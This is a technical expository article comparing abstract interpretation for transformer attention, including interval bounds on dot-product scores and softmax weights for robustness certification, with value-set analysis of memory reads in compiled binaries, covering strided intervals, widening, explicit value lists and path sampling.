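# Abstract interpretation and bound propagation through softmax attention

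## Attention as a read whose target depends on the input

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its attention heads carry information from one position in the sequence to another. The input determines which positions a head reads from, so a small change to the input can alter both what a position holds and how much the head takes from it. Verification methods for transformers aim to prove statements about every input in a set, for example that no slight change to a film review changes the network's classification from positive to negative. This requires a bound on each head's output across the whole set.

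Program analysts faced a similar problem decades earlier with instructions that read from an address computed at run time. Many of their methods are based on abstract interpretation, a framework that Cousot and Cousot introduced in *Abstract interpretation* (1977). Several neural network verifiers apply the same framework to attention.

### One attention head

When a text reaches an attention head, the network holds one vector per position, $z_1, \dots, z_n$. The head multiplies each of them by three matrices that training has fixed, and obtains a query $q_j = W_Q^\top z_j$, a key $k_j = W_K^\top z_j$ and a value vector $v_j = W_V^\top z_j$. The query works as a search term, the key as a label to match it against, and the value vector as the content filed under that label. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined the operation that combines them. For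 the query at position $i$ it has three steps:

$$s_j = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j a_j v_j .$$

The first step gives every visible position a score, the dot product of query and key divided by the square root of their dimension $d_k$, because dot products tend to grow with the dimension. The second step, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The third uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. In a language model, position $i$ attends only to itself and earlier positions, because a mask sets every later score to minus infinity and the corresponding weight to zero. The head then multiplies the result by another matrix, $W_O$, and adds it to the vector at position $i$. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) notes that GPT-2 small,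 a model on which verification researchers still test their methods, has 144 such heads, with token vectors of 768 numbers and queries and keys of 64.

Suppose three positions hold the one-dimensional value vectors 10, 20 and 30, and their scores are 4, 1 and 0. The weights are then about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the output is about 10.8, close to the first position's value. If the query changes so that the scores become 1, 4 and 0, the output becomes about 19.7 with the same stored values, so the head has in effect read from the second position instead of the first.

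*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) classes softmax as a global activation function because each output depends on all the inputs. Raising one score lowers every other weight, even if the other scores stay the same. By contrast, ReLU, the most common function that verifiers of simpler networks deal with, replaces negative numbers with zero and treats each coordinate separately.

### Memory addressed by content

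The description of attention as a memory read predates the transformer. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) attached a neural network to a table of memory rows. In content-based addressing, one of their two mechanisms for selecting rows, the network emits a key vector, compares it with each row, and passes the similarities through a softmax. The read returns the average of all rows, weighted by the softmax outputs. Graves and colleagues called such reads "blurry", in contrast with a digital computer, which addresses a single element. They chose blurry reads because they are differentiable, so gradient descent can train the network. An attention head performs the same computation, but with a scaled dot product instead of cosine similarity and with separate vectors for matching and for content. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026), a recent descendant,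 also compares content-based addressing to attention.

The second mechanism in Neural Turing Machines addresses memory by location, shifting the focus from one row to its neighbour. Graves and colleagues pointed out that content addressing can do the same if the stored content includes its own position. In the transformer, Vaswani and colleagues likewise encoded each token's position by adding a pattern of sines and cosines to its vector, hoping that heads would learn to attend to tokens at a fixed distance.

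There is direct evidence that large trained models use attention in this way on at least some tasks. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. They hypothesized that the model keeps a reference (roughly, "first drink" or "second drink") next to the drink's token, and a second copy at the end of the question. Under this hypothesis, the first copy serves as an address and the second as a pointer that attention follows to it.

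To test this, they ran the model on a story whose answer was coffee and replaced the last token's internal vector with the one from another story, whose answer was tea. After layer 56, the swap made the model answer tea in all 80 test cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it made the model answer beer, the other drink in the original story. So at that depth the transplanted vector contained a reference to a drink, not yet the drink itself, and the model looked up the reference in the original story.

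Not every head behaves like a pointer. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts each head's attention weight into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, and finds that almost every head mixes several. For the median head, the largest operation accounts for less than a quarter of the weight. That figure excludes weight on "sink" tokens, which receive a head's attention when there is nothing useful to retrieve, so a large weight on a sink is not a useful read. The equations are the same however the weight is spread, and a verifier has to bound diffuse heads just as it bounds sharp ones.

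### The same question about a program

The program statement `x = a[i]` copies element $i$ of the array `a` into `x`. If the program computes $i$ from its input, we can't tell from the program text alone which element that will be. Compiled code doesn't even have the array, only an instruction that loads from a numerical address. In *Analyzing Memory Accesses in x86 Executables*, Balakrishnan and Reps studied compiled programs, including worms and virus-infected code, for which an analyst has no trustworthy information about variables. Their value-set analysis tracks integers and addresses through the program using strided intervals, which are sets of evenly spaced integers.

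In both cases, the question is what the read can return over all admitted inputs. If the array holds 10, 20 and 30, and $i$ can be 0 or 1, then `x` is either 10 or 20. If the scores in the earlier attention example move continuously from 4, 1, 0 to 1, 4, 0, the head's output passes through every number between 10.8 and 19.7. Halfway, where the first two scores are both 2.5, it returns 15.6, which no position holds. The third position also contributes throughout, since an exponential is never zero.

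For the program, then, the answer is a set of memory cells and their contents. For attention, a list of positions would give almost no information, because it would always include every visible position. A useful answer has to bound how much weight each position can receive and what that position can hold at the time. If a head put all its weight on the highest-scoring position, a simplification that theorists call hard attention, the two cases would be nearly the same.

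### Abstract interpretation in two steps

A set of inputs to a neural network is usually infinite, so we cannot run the network on every member. We would like to pass the whole set $X$ through a function $f$ at once to get $f(X) = \{f(x) : x \in X\}$, but the exact result is often too irregular to write down. Abstract interpretation replaces it with a set that contains it and has a simple shape.

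The analyst first picks an abstract domain, the family of shapes the analysis may use. Intervals $[l, u]$ are the simplest useful choice. Each operation then needs a transfer function, a rule that takes a shape describing the operation's inputs and returns a shape containing every output the operation can produce from those inputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses the example of a tiny network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2)$. Suppose $x_1$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and $x_2$ in $[-3, 1]$.

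1. The sum is smallest when both inputs are smallest, at $2 \cdot 0 - 3 = -3$, and largest when both are largest, at $2 \cdot 1 + 1 = 3$. The transfer function returns $[-3, 3]$.
2. ReLU never decreases as its argument grows, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends. The transfer function returns $[0, 3]$.

Two lines of arithmetic prove that, for infinitely many inputs, the output never exceeds 3. The proof requires each transfer function to be sound, meaning that the set it returns includes every possible result. If $F$ is the transfer function for $f$, then $f(X) \subseteq F(X)$ for every shape $X$ in the domain. A composition of sound transfer functions is also sound, so an analyst can prove soundness once for each kind of operation and then chain the rules through a network of any depth.

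A sound result may still contain values that cannot occur, in which case it is an over-approximation. Its slack is the distance between the bound it gives and the true worst case. In the example the slack is zero, since the inputs $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ produce 3. This is mostly luck, because each input happens to appear only once in the formula.

The expression $x - x$, with $x$ in $[0, 1]$, is always 0. The interval rule for subtraction computes the lower bound as the smallest first term minus the largest second term, and the upper bound as the largest first term minus the smallest second term, which gives $[0 - 1,\ 1 - 0] = [-1, 1]$. This interval is sound because it contains 0, but its upper bound has a slack of 1. With $x$ in $[0, w]$, the slack is $w$, so it grows in proportion to the input uncertainty.

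The rule went wrong because its inputs were two intervals, with nothing to indicate that both described the same number. Albarghouthi calls the interval domain non-relational for this reason. The pairs $(x, x)$ form the diagonal of a square, but two intervals can describe only the full square. Other domains can represent the diagonal but require more computation. Zonotopes, for instance, express every quantity in terms of a shared list of unknowns, so the unknowns cancel when $x$ is subtracted from itself.

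Attention uses the same quantities in several places. Changing one token changes both its key and its value vector, and also the query if the token is at the reading position. In the softmax, each exponential appears in both the numerator and the denominator. An analysis that doesn't track these dependencies must allow for combinations that no input produces, such as the key from one version of a token paired with the value vector from another. Products of two uncertain quantities, such as those in the scores, make the dependencies even harder to track.

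### The robustness problem

Verifiers for transformers usually aim at one particular property. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, state it for a classifier with two classes. Take a sentence $X_0$ that the network classifies correctly, as class $c$. Choose some of its positions, and let the vector at each of them move by at most $\epsilon$, while the others stay fixed. The distance comes from a norm: the Euclidean norm allows a round ball about the original vector, and the maximum norm allows a box in which each coordinate may move by $\epsilon$. Call the set of all resulting inputs $S_\epsilon$. The network gives each class a score $y$ (not an attention score), and the quantity of interest is the smallest margin by which the correct class wins:

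$$\delta_\epsilon = \min_{X \in S_\epsilon} \bigl( y_c(X) - y_{1-c}(X) \bigr).$$

If $\delta_\epsilon$ is positive, no admitted change alters the prediction. With more than two classes, the verifier checks one such margin for each rival.

The balls lie in the space of embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network, and most points in that space correspond to no word. A proof for a small ball may therefore cover no actual word substitution. It still rules out a lot of network behaviour, and a ball is much easier to describe than a list of sentences.

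Computing $\delta_\epsilon$ exactly is NP-hard even for simple ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves all cases in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. Shi and colleagues therefore compute a sound lower bound $\delta_\epsilon^L \le \delta_\epsilon$. A positive lower bound proves robustness. Repeating the computation for different values of $\epsilon$ gives the certified radius, the largest perturbation size for which the lower bound is positive.

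Ataei poses a smaller version of the problem for a single head, which is to find the largest value of $c^\top y_i$ over all admitted tokens for a fixed direction $c$ (here a vector, not a class). With a suitable $c$, $c^\top y_i$ measures the head's direct contribution to the margin between two candidate next words, if the network's final rescaling step is held fixed. A certificate is any number provably at least as large as the maximum, and its slack is the amount by which it exceeds the maximum.

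A failed proof is much less informative than a successful one. If a verifier returns a lower bound of $-0.3$ on the margin, the true minimum might be $0.4$, in which case the network is robust and the verifier's bound is $0.7$ too low. The true minimum might also be $-0.2$, in which case some admitted input flips the prediction. The verifier's output is the same in both cases. Program analysts have the same problem with false alarms, which the online introduction *Abstract Interpretation* describes as warnings about violations that no execution commits. For programs in general, undecidability rules out a tool that always terminates, misses no violations and never raises a false alarm.

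Finding an input in $S_\epsilon$ with a negative margin would show that the network is fragile there. If a search finds no such input, the question stays open, because the search may have missed one. A guarantee on the slack would also help, but according to Ataei, earlier verifiers for attention had none. Slack also complicates comparisons between networks. When a method certifies a larger radius for network A than for network B, A may be more robust, or it may only be easier for that method to bound.

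## Value-set analysis: which memory an instruction can read

Value-set analysis, which Balakrishnan and Reps published in 2004, lists the memory cells that an instruction in a compiled program may read. A load from a computed address is the counterpart of an attention head's read, and slack means that the list includes cells the load never reads.

### Memory without variables

A compiler replaces a program's named variables with numerical addresses and registers (the processor's few built-in storage slots). Some instructions contain the address itself and need no analysis. Others compute it from registers, typically as base + index × scale + offset, so the analyst has to know what the registers can hold. The processor also has no types to distinguish addresses from integers. *WYSINWYX* (Balakrishnan, 2007), the thesis that extends the method, gives an example in which 8 is an address in one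 instruction and an ordinary integer a few lines later.

Value-set analysis tracks the contents of memory as well as registers, because programs constantly load registers from memory. Alto, an earlier tool by Debray and colleagues, assumed that a register could hold anything after such a load. Value-set analysis also tracks addresses and integers together, since address arithmetic mixes the two.

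Value-set analysis divides memory into regions: one for global data, one for each procedure's local variables, and one for each instruction that requests a block of memory while the program runs (from the "heap"). It represents an address as a region and an offset within it. Modeling memory as one long array of bytes would work badly for two reasons. Procedures reuse the same stretch of memory for their local variables, so one address can belong to different variables at different times, and nothing in the code fixes where heap blocks will be. A region can stand for many real pieces of memory, such as a thousand blocks requested by one instruction in a loop.

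Within a region, the analysis uses abstract locations in place of variables. Compiled code usually reaches a global variable at a fixed address and a local one at a fixed offset, so the constants in the code show roughly where variables begin. An abstract location is the stretch of memory from one such address or offset up to the next. Balakrishnan and Reps give the example of a procedure whose ten-element array of four-byte integers starts at offset −40. The code also refers to the sixth element, at offset −20, so the analysis splits the array into two abstract locations of twenty bytes each. The analysis also treats registers as abstract locations.

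### Strided intervals

At each point in the program, every abstract location has a value-set, which consists of one strided interval per region. The strided interval $s[l, u]$ is the set

$$\{\, i : l \le i \le u,\ i - l \text{ is a multiple of } s \,\},$$

and a single number has stride 0. Ordinary integers share an entry with global addresses, because nothing in the machine distinguishes them. The set {1, 3, 5, 9} becomes 2[1,9], which also contains 7.

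The stride matters because memory accesses can straddle variables. Suppose variable `x` occupies four bytes from address 1000 and `y` the next four, and a pointer holds either 1000 or 1004. The strided interval 4[1000,1004] contains only these two addresses, so a four-byte read through the pointer returns `x` or `y`. The plain interval [1000,1004] also contains 1001, and a four-byte read from there would combine three bytes of `x` with one byte of `y`. The result could be any number, including an address the program never stored.

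The statement `x = a[i]` reads from the array `a`, which starts at offset −40, with $i$ between 0 and 9. The index has the strided interval 1[0,9]. Multiplying by the element size gives 4[0,36], and adding the start of the array gives 4[−40,−4]. This interval contains exactly the ten correct addresses.

The transfer function for addition is

$$s_1[l_1,u_1] + s_2[l_2,u_2] = \gcd(s_1,s_2)\,[\,l_1+l_2,\ u_1+u_2\,].$$

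The rule is sound because every sum differs from $l_1 + l_2$ by a multiple of $s_1$ plus a multiple of $s_2$, and the greatest common divisor divides both. If one end of the result may overflow the 32-bit range while the other does not, the rule in the thesis returns the set of all 32-bit numbers. The rule often loses little precision. For 4[0,36] plus 6[0,12], it returns 2[0,48], whose 25 members are all real sums except 2 and 46.

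The analysis loses much more where paths through the program meet. Say one branch of an `if` leaves a pointer at offset 0 or 4, and the other leaves it at offset 100. After the `if`, the analysis keeps a single strided interval that covers both cases, called their join. Redini, Wang and colleagues give a rule for computing it in their paper on *BinTrimmer*, a tool that removes unused code from binaries. The join keeps the outer ends, and its stride is the greatest common divisor of the two strides and the distance between those ends. For 4[0,4] and 0[100,100], the stride is gcd(4, 0, 100) = 4. The join is therefore 4[0,100], which has 26 members, though the pointer can take only 3 of those values.

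Both ends of 4[0,100] are real offsets, so the analysis would still give the largest possible offset exactly. All 23 false members lie between those ends. If the third offset had been 101 instead of 100, the stride would have dropped to 1 and the set would have had 102 members.

Strided intervals don't always have a unique best join. Redini and colleagues place the numbers on a circle, because machine arithmetic wraps around and whether a number is signed can't be determined from a binary. With four-bit numbers, {2, 4} and {8, 10, 12, 14} have two smallest covers, both in steps of 2. One runs from 2 to 14, and the other runs from 8 to 14, then wraps around to 0 and ends at 4. Each has seven members and neither contains the other. The result of several joins can depend on their order, so the tool tries several orders and keeps the smallest set it finds.

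### Reading and writing through 4[0,100]

Suppose a global region contains 26 four-byte abstract locations, at offsets 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 100. The locations at offsets 0, 4 and 100 hold 10, 20 and 30 respectively, and the rest hold 0. A real read through the pointer returns 10, 20 or 30.

To interpret the read, the analysis joins the contents of all 26 locations. This gives 10[0,30], which adds only one false value, 0. The loss of precision depends on the contents of the 23 locations that the program never reads at this point. If one of them held 7, the stride would fall to 1 and the result would be 1[0,30], which has 31 members. If one of them could hold anything, the result would be "any value".

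A write is worse, since its effects persist. Let the program store 5 through the same pointer. In a real run one location changes and the other 25 keep their contents, but the analysis can't tell which one changes. It must therefore perform a weak update, in which each location may hold either its old contents or the new value:

- The location at offset 0 goes from 10 to 5[5,10]. This is as good as it could be, because the program may indeed have written to offset 4 or 100 instead.
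- The location at offset 48 goes from 0 to 5[0,5], although no execution writes there. If the program later stores 8 through the pointer, the set becomes 1[0,8], with nine members, while the real location still holds 0.

If the pointer could only have been 0, the analysis would have made a strong update, replacing 10 with 5 and leaving the other locations unchanged. In the 2004 version, a strong update requires exactly one fully covered target. That target must not belong to the heap or to a procedure that can call itself, because an abstract location there may stand for many real ones, and the instruction changes only one of them. If a write might cover only part of a location, the analysis sets that location to "any value".

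Because of the restriction on the heap, the analysis often can't determine which function a C++ program calls. Many objects in C++ begin with the address of a table of functions, and the program calls a function by looking it up in this table. A new heap block has unknown contents, so the analysis starts with "any value". When the program writes the table's address into the block, a weak update joins that address with "any value", which leaves "any value". According to the analysis, a later call through the table could go anywhere.

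Balakrishnan addresses this by giving each allocating instruction two regions, one for the block it allocated most recently and one for all older blocks. The first region always describes a single real block, so the analysis can perform strong updates on it. With this change, the analysis identified the targets of 60% of such calls on average.

### Loops

Each time the analysis goes around a loop, it joins the new state at a program point with the previous state there, and it continues until nothing changes. In the example with the ten-element array, a pointer starts at offset −40 and advances by 4 each time, so its strided interval grows from 0[−40,−40] to 4[−40,−36], then to 4[−40,−32]. Continuing in steps of 4 could take billions of rounds on a 32-bit machine, so the analysis applies widening, which moves an end of the interval to its extreme value if that end has changed since the last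 visit. The pointer's interval becomes 4[−40,∞], and the iteration soon stops.

This is sound, but the set now includes the location of the return address, which determines where execution resumes when the procedure ends. Attackers who exploit buffer overruns try to overwrite this location, and the analysis cannot rule out that a harmless loop overwrites it too.

Balakrishnan and Reps recover the lost bound from a separate analysis, which finds linear equations between registers. In the example it finds that the pointer always equals the stack pointer (fixed at −44) plus 4 times the loop counter, plus 4. The loop continues only while the counter is below 5, so the counter lies in 1[0,4], and the pointer must lie in

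$$-44 + 4 \cdot 1[0,4] + 4 = 4[-40,-24].$$

These are the addresses of the first five elements. The method also uses loop conditions to limit widening itself. If a variable's set grows from 3[5,11] to 3[5,14] and the condition $x \le 28$ holds, the analysis widens the set to 3[5,26] rather than to infinity. Neither remedy helps when the loop's condition doesn't depend on an index, as when a program advances until it reaches a zero byte.

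Even with the exact addresses, the 2004 analysis can determine little about the array's contents after the writes. The first half of the array is one abstract location of twenty bytes, and each write covers only four of them, so the analysis records the location's contents as "any value". The method in the thesis therefore alternates value-set analysis with a second algorithm, which uses the pattern of accesses to divide abstract locations into array elements and fields. On average, the combination correctly identified over 88% of local variables and over 89% of the fields of heap objects. IDAPro, the commercial disassembler that supplied the initial abstract locations, identified 83% of the local variables and none of the heap fields.

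### Measured precision

In 2004, Balakrishnan and Reps counted the pairs of instructions in which one might read what the other had written, using both the full analysis and a crude version that tracked registers but assumed that memory could contain anything. On six programs, tracking memory removed between 0.8% (gcc) and 7% (grep) of the pairs, a small improvement for the added complexity. The tests used the early version of the analysis, which ignored the effects of library functions.

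The thesis measures something closer to the question of this section, namely how often the analysis provides useful information about an access whose address the program computes. A read fails this test if even one of the locations it may touch could hold anything. Balakrishnan tested 16 C++ examples, 17 Windows device drivers and 8 Windows executables, and reports geometric means for each group after the final round:

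| Kind of access | C++ examples | Device drivers | Executables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect writes, some useful information | 83% | 33% | 22% |
| Indirect writes, definitely useful information | 80% | 30% | 19% |
| Indirect reads, definitely useful information | 46% | 29% | 6% |

In the executables, which have between 14,000 and 61,000 instructions, the analysis therefore gave no useful answer for about 94% of indirect reads. It succeeded between 84% and 92% of the time for reads from a fixed address or stack offset in the same eight programs, so the difficulty lies in the computed addresses. The analysis also does worse on reads than on writes in every group, as expected, because a useful answer about a read requires a bound on the contents as well as on the address.

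Balakrishnan blames the loss of precision on widening in particular, and adds that the non-relational domain makes it worse. The linear equations supply only some of the missing relations because they cover only registers. A later change to how the analysis combines information when a procedure returns raised the three figures for the drivers substantially, to 90%, 85% and 81%. Much of the drivers' initial loss of precision therefore came from how the analysis passed sets through the program, not from strided intervals themselves.

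These percentages don't show how tight the sets are. A read counts as a success whether its set has 3 false members or 300.

The tool also doesn't guarantee soundness for every binary. It assumes that the program follows ordinary compiler conventions and doesn't modify its own code. If the analysis concludes that a jump could go to any address, the tool warns the user and continues without adding new paths, so it may miss real behaviour. Balakrishnan and Reps argue that a tool that warns about threats to its soundness may be more useful than one that is always sound but provides almost no information.

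### Jump targets that follow no pattern

Programs also read addresses to jump to them. A compiler may translate a choice among ten cases into a table of code addresses that starts at 1000, with a jump to the address stored at 1000 + 4 × index. With an index in 1[0,9], the analysis computes that the jump reads from 4[1000,1036], which is exactly the set of addresses of the table's ten slots. The slots are evenly spaced, but the code addresses stored in them are not, because they depend on where the compiler put each piece of code.

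The criticism in *Refinement-based CFG Reconstruction from Unstructured Programs* (Bardin, Herrmann and Védrine, 2011) starts from the false targets that an interval can include. If a jump's true targets are 1355, 1356 and 2126, the smallest interval containing them has 772 members, over 99% of them false. Adding a stride doesn't help, because two of the targets are adjacent and the stride would have to be 1.

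False jump targets do more harm than false values elsewhere, because the analysis goes on to treat the bytes at each target as code that the program might run. In one of their examples, a variable can be 0, 1 or 2, and the program multiplies it by 10, adds 10 and jumps to the result. The real targets are 10, 20 and 30. An interval analysis also follows a jump to 11, where an instruction that the program can never reach leads back to an earlier line. The value 11 now enters the calculation, widening pushes the interval to its extreme, and the jump appears to go anywhere. (A strided interval would avoid this particular accident, with 10[10,30], but not the one with 1355.)

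Their remedy is to store an explicit list of at most $k$ values. The list is exact, so {0, 4, 100} stays three values instead of becoming all 26 multiples of 4 from 0 to 100. When the list grows longer than $k$, the analysis replaces it with "any value". On 12 small C programs with 21 computed jumps and 123 real targets, the analysis resolved 6 jumps with $k = 5$ and 13 with $k = 10$. With $k = 15$, it resolved all 21 and reported 9 false targets.

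For comparison, Bardin and colleagues worked out by hand the most precise description other domains could give of each jump's targets. Strided intervals would include at least 498 false targets, about four for each real one, and plain intervals at least 5,337. These are best-case figures for the other domains, because they assume no precision is lost earlier in the program.

Keeping long lists for every variable at every point takes a lot of computation, so the procedure gives each variable its own limit on list length at each point, starting at 0. When a jump target becomes "any value", the procedure traces the loss of precision back to the places where a list overflowed, raises the limits there, and starts again. On an aircraft program with 32,405 instructions, 51 computed jumps and 461 real targets, this took 18 minutes and left 42 false targets. A uniform limit of 20 left only 6 false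 targets but took 44 minutes, and a uniform limit of 15 failed to resolve 6 of the jumps. The average limit in the refined analysis was below 1.2, so very few values needed a long list.

The method remains sound, and it suits jumps because a jump usually has few targets. No jump in the aircraft program had more than 16. The method is less suited to a pointer that sweeps through an array of ten thousand elements, because an explicit list of its addresses needs ten thousand entries, while a strided interval describes them with three numbers.

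### Sampling paths instead

Zhang, You and colleagues (2019), in *BDA*, raise broader objections to value-set analysis. Strides tend to shrink to 1 as a program combines more values. For example, the sum of 4[0,36] and 7[0,7] is 1[0,43], which has 44 members, although only 20 sums are possible. Once the stride is 1, four-byte accesses can straddle locations, and the contents become "any value". These losses of precision accumulate over a whole program. In a word-processing program from a standard benchmark suite, value-set analysis reports that one write inside a loop may affect every memory read that follows. Oversized sets also slow the analysis, because a write must update every location in the set, and most public implementations failed on many programs in the suite.

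BDA avoids joins by analyzing one path at a time. It selects complete paths through the program at random, draws random values for external inputs, and computes a single value for each instruction each time the path executes it. After analyzing the paths, it collects their values and looks for instructions that share an address. A final step combines evidence from different paths to recover some dependences that no single sampled path showed.

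BDA aims to choose every path equally often. Suppose a procedure makes five checks in a row and returns early if any of them succeeds, which gives it six possible paths. Tossing a fair coin at each check would reach the end only once in 32 attempts on average, whereas BDA aims to reach it once in six.

Sampling can work because many different paths usually reveal the same dependence. A program with $n$ statements has at most about $n^2$ pairs of dependent instructions, but it may have around $2^n$ paths. Input values add a further element of chance. If a write and a read use two random indices that coincide with probability $1/c$, then $m$ samples of the path reveal the dependence with probability

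$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{c}\right)^m .$$

For $c = 100$ and 500 samples, this is about 99.3%.

On the benchmark suite, BDA reported a seventy-fifth as many dependences as Alto. On the programs where value-set analysis produced a result, BDA reported a sixth as many as that analysis did. For calls to computed addresses, BDA found an average of 767 targets per program, while IDA, the current name of the disassembler mentioned above, found 4.

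In return, BDA gives up soundness. Its guarantee is probabilistic and depends on assumptions about how paths and inputs are distributed. The samples may miss a dependence that appears only for one rare input value. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable for tasks such as studying malware, where an analyst can tolerate a few omissions more easily than thousands of false reports, but not for transformations that must preserve a program's behaviour. *BinTrimmer* performs such a transformation, and a missed jump target could lead it to erase code that the program needs.

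BDA missed an average of 0.19% of the dependences that occurred when the benchmark programs ran on their standard inputs. This figure excludes dependences that those inputs never triggered, which a sound analysis would also have to include.

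## Interval bounds on scores and attention weights

The simplest analysis of an attention head keeps a plain interval for each score and weight. Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds for every number in the network, layer by layer, with one transfer function for each kind of operation. Interval arithmetic is older than computer science, and Albarghouthi traces its use in neural network verification to several papers from 2018. The early rules covered multiplication by fixed weights and functions such as ReLU. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) added the rules for dot products and softmax that attention needs.

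### From tokens to scores

The analysis starts with an interval for each coordinate of each token vector. If every coordinate may move by $\epsilon$, the interval is the original value plus or minus $\epsilon$. Jia and colleagues instead covered word substitutions. They allowed each word in a text to change to any of a few similar words, which gives the film reviews in their data a median of $10^{31}$ variants. For each word, they took the smallest box containing the vectors of all its substitutes. Together, these boxes cover every variant of a review with two numbers per coordinate.

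The head multiplies the token vectors by fixed matrices, so each query coordinate is a weighted sum of token coordinates. The transfer function multiplies each interval by its weight, swaps the ends if the weight is negative, then adds the lower ends and upper ends separately. If the token coordinates vary independently, the resulting interval is exact for each query coordinate taken alone. The same holds for keys and values. However, a query and a key may be different weighted sums of the same token coordinates, and two separate intervals don't capture that relationship.

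This starts to matter when the head multiplies a query coordinate by a key coordinate. In the previous step one factor was a fixed weight, but now both factors vary. Shi and colleagues count such products among the main difficulties in verifying transformers. If we hold one factor fixed, the product is linear in the other, so its extremes lie at the ends of the interval. The transfer function therefore only has to compare four products:

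$$[l,u]\cdot[l',u'] = [\min B,\ \max B], \qquad B = \{\,ll',\ lu',\ ul',\ uu'\,\}.$$

Interval multiplication needs all four endpoint products because endpoints can be negative. For $[-1,1]$ times $[-3,-2]$, multiplying the two lower endpoints gives 3 and multiplying the two upper endpoints gives $-2$, but the correct answer is $[-3,3]$.

Now suppose a token attends to itself, and one of its coordinates is $e$, which can be anything in $[-1,1]$. Let the query be $q = 2 + e$ and the key $k = 2 - e$. Both lie in $[1,3]$, so the rule gives $[1,9]$ for the product. But

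$$qk = (2+e)(2-e) = 4 - e^2,$$

which lies in $[3,4]$. To reach 9, $q$ and $k$ would both have to be 3, so $e$ would have to be 1 and $-1$ at once. If the key came from another token that varied independently, the product could take every value in $[1,9]$ and the rule would be exact.

The interval remains loose even when the perturbation is small. With $e$ in $[-r,r]$, the product's true range is $[4-r^2,\ 4]$ and its interval is $[(2-r)^2,\ (2+r)^2]$, so the slack at the upper end is $4r + r^2$. As $r$ decreases, this slack shrinks roughly in proportion to $r$, while the width of the true range shrinks in proportion to $r^2$. For $r = 0.01$, the product varies by only 0.0001, but its interval has length 0.08.

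The analysis then adds the product intervals over all coordinates and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If each of the 64 coordinates in GPT-2 small behaved like the example with $r = 0.01$, the score would move by 0.0008 and its interval would have length 0.64. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) describes this coordinate-by-coordinate method as a simple fallback that tighter rules for products can replace.

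### From scores to attention weights

The analysis now has an interval $[s_j^{\text{lo}}, s_j^{\text{hi}}]$ for each score in a row of attention. Together these intervals form a score box, in which each score may take any value in its interval regardless of the others. The next step is to apply the softmax, $a_j = e^{s_j} / \sum_l e^{s_l}$.

It would be sound to handle the exponentials, the sum and the division with separate interval rules, but these would let $e^{s_j}$ take a high value above the line and a low value below it. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{s_j}$ removes the repetition:

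$$a_j = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq j} e^{s_l - s_j}}.$$

The weight rises with the key's own score and falls as any other score rises. It is therefore smallest when its own score is at its minimum and all the others are at their maximum, and largest in the opposite case. Ataei states the result as

$$a_j^{\text{lo}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq j} e^{s_l^{\text{hi}} - s_j^{\text{lo}}}}, \qquad a_j^{\text{hi}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq j} e^{s_l^{\text{lo}} - s_j^{\text{hi}}}}.$$

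Jia and colleagues had used the same upper bound in 2019, in a slightly different form. For a single weight, the formula gives the tightest bounds possible over the score box, because the weight reaches each bound at one corner of the box.

Suppose three keys have nominal scores 2, 0 and 0, and each score can vary independently by up to $r$ in either direction. The score width, the length of the widest interval in the score box, is $2r$. The margin of the first key, its lowest possible score minus the highest possible score of any other key, is $(2 - r) - r = 2 - 2r$.

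| $r$ | Score width | Margin of first key | First weight | Second and third weights (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.787 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | [0.576, 0.909] | [0.042, 0.245] |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | [0.333, 0.965] | [0.016, 0.468] |

At $r = 0.5$, for instance, the first weight is lowest when the scores are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives $1/(1 + 2e^{-1}) = 0.576$. Bounding the exponentials, the sum and the division separately would give the interval $[0.290,\ 2.14]$, even though no weight can exceed 1.

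Ataei derives two consequences from the formula. The first concerns the weights at the midpoint of the score box, $\hat a_j$. If the score width is $\Delta$, then

$$e^{-\Delta}\,\hat a_j \;\le\; a_j^{\text{lo}} \;\le\; a_j^{\text{hi}} \;\le\; e^{\Delta}\,\hat a_j .$$

If each score lies in an interval of width at most $\Delta$, every attention weight stays within a factor $e^{\Delta}$ of its value at the midpoint scores. Write the weight on key $i$ as $1/\sum_j e^{s_j - s_i}$. Each score can move at most $\Delta/2$ from its midpoint, so each difference $s_j - s_i$ can move at most $\Delta$, and each exponential in the denominator can change by at most a factor $e^{\Delta}$. The bound doesn't depend on the number of keys. Even with a million keys, a score width of 0.1 changes each weight by at most about 10.5% from its midpoint value.

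In the example with $r = 0.5$, the factor is $e \approx 2.72$. It bounds the third weight between 0.039 and 0.290, close to the exact interval $[0.042, 0.245]$. For the first weight it gives only a lower bound of 0.290, which is much weaker than the formula's result. The factor works well for small weights but is loose for weights close to 1, which have little room to grow.

The second consequence applies when some key has a positive margin $\gamma$. Each of the other $n - 1$ scores is then at least $\gamma$ lower, so each exponential in that key's denominator is at most $e^{-\gamma}$, and its weight is at least

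$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\gamma}} .$$

The total weight on all keys other than that one shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so with a large margin the head behaves almost like a program that reads from one known address. In the example, a margin of 1 guarantees a weight of 0.576. At $r = 1$ the margin is zero and the guaranteed weight falls to a third, because all three scores can be equal.

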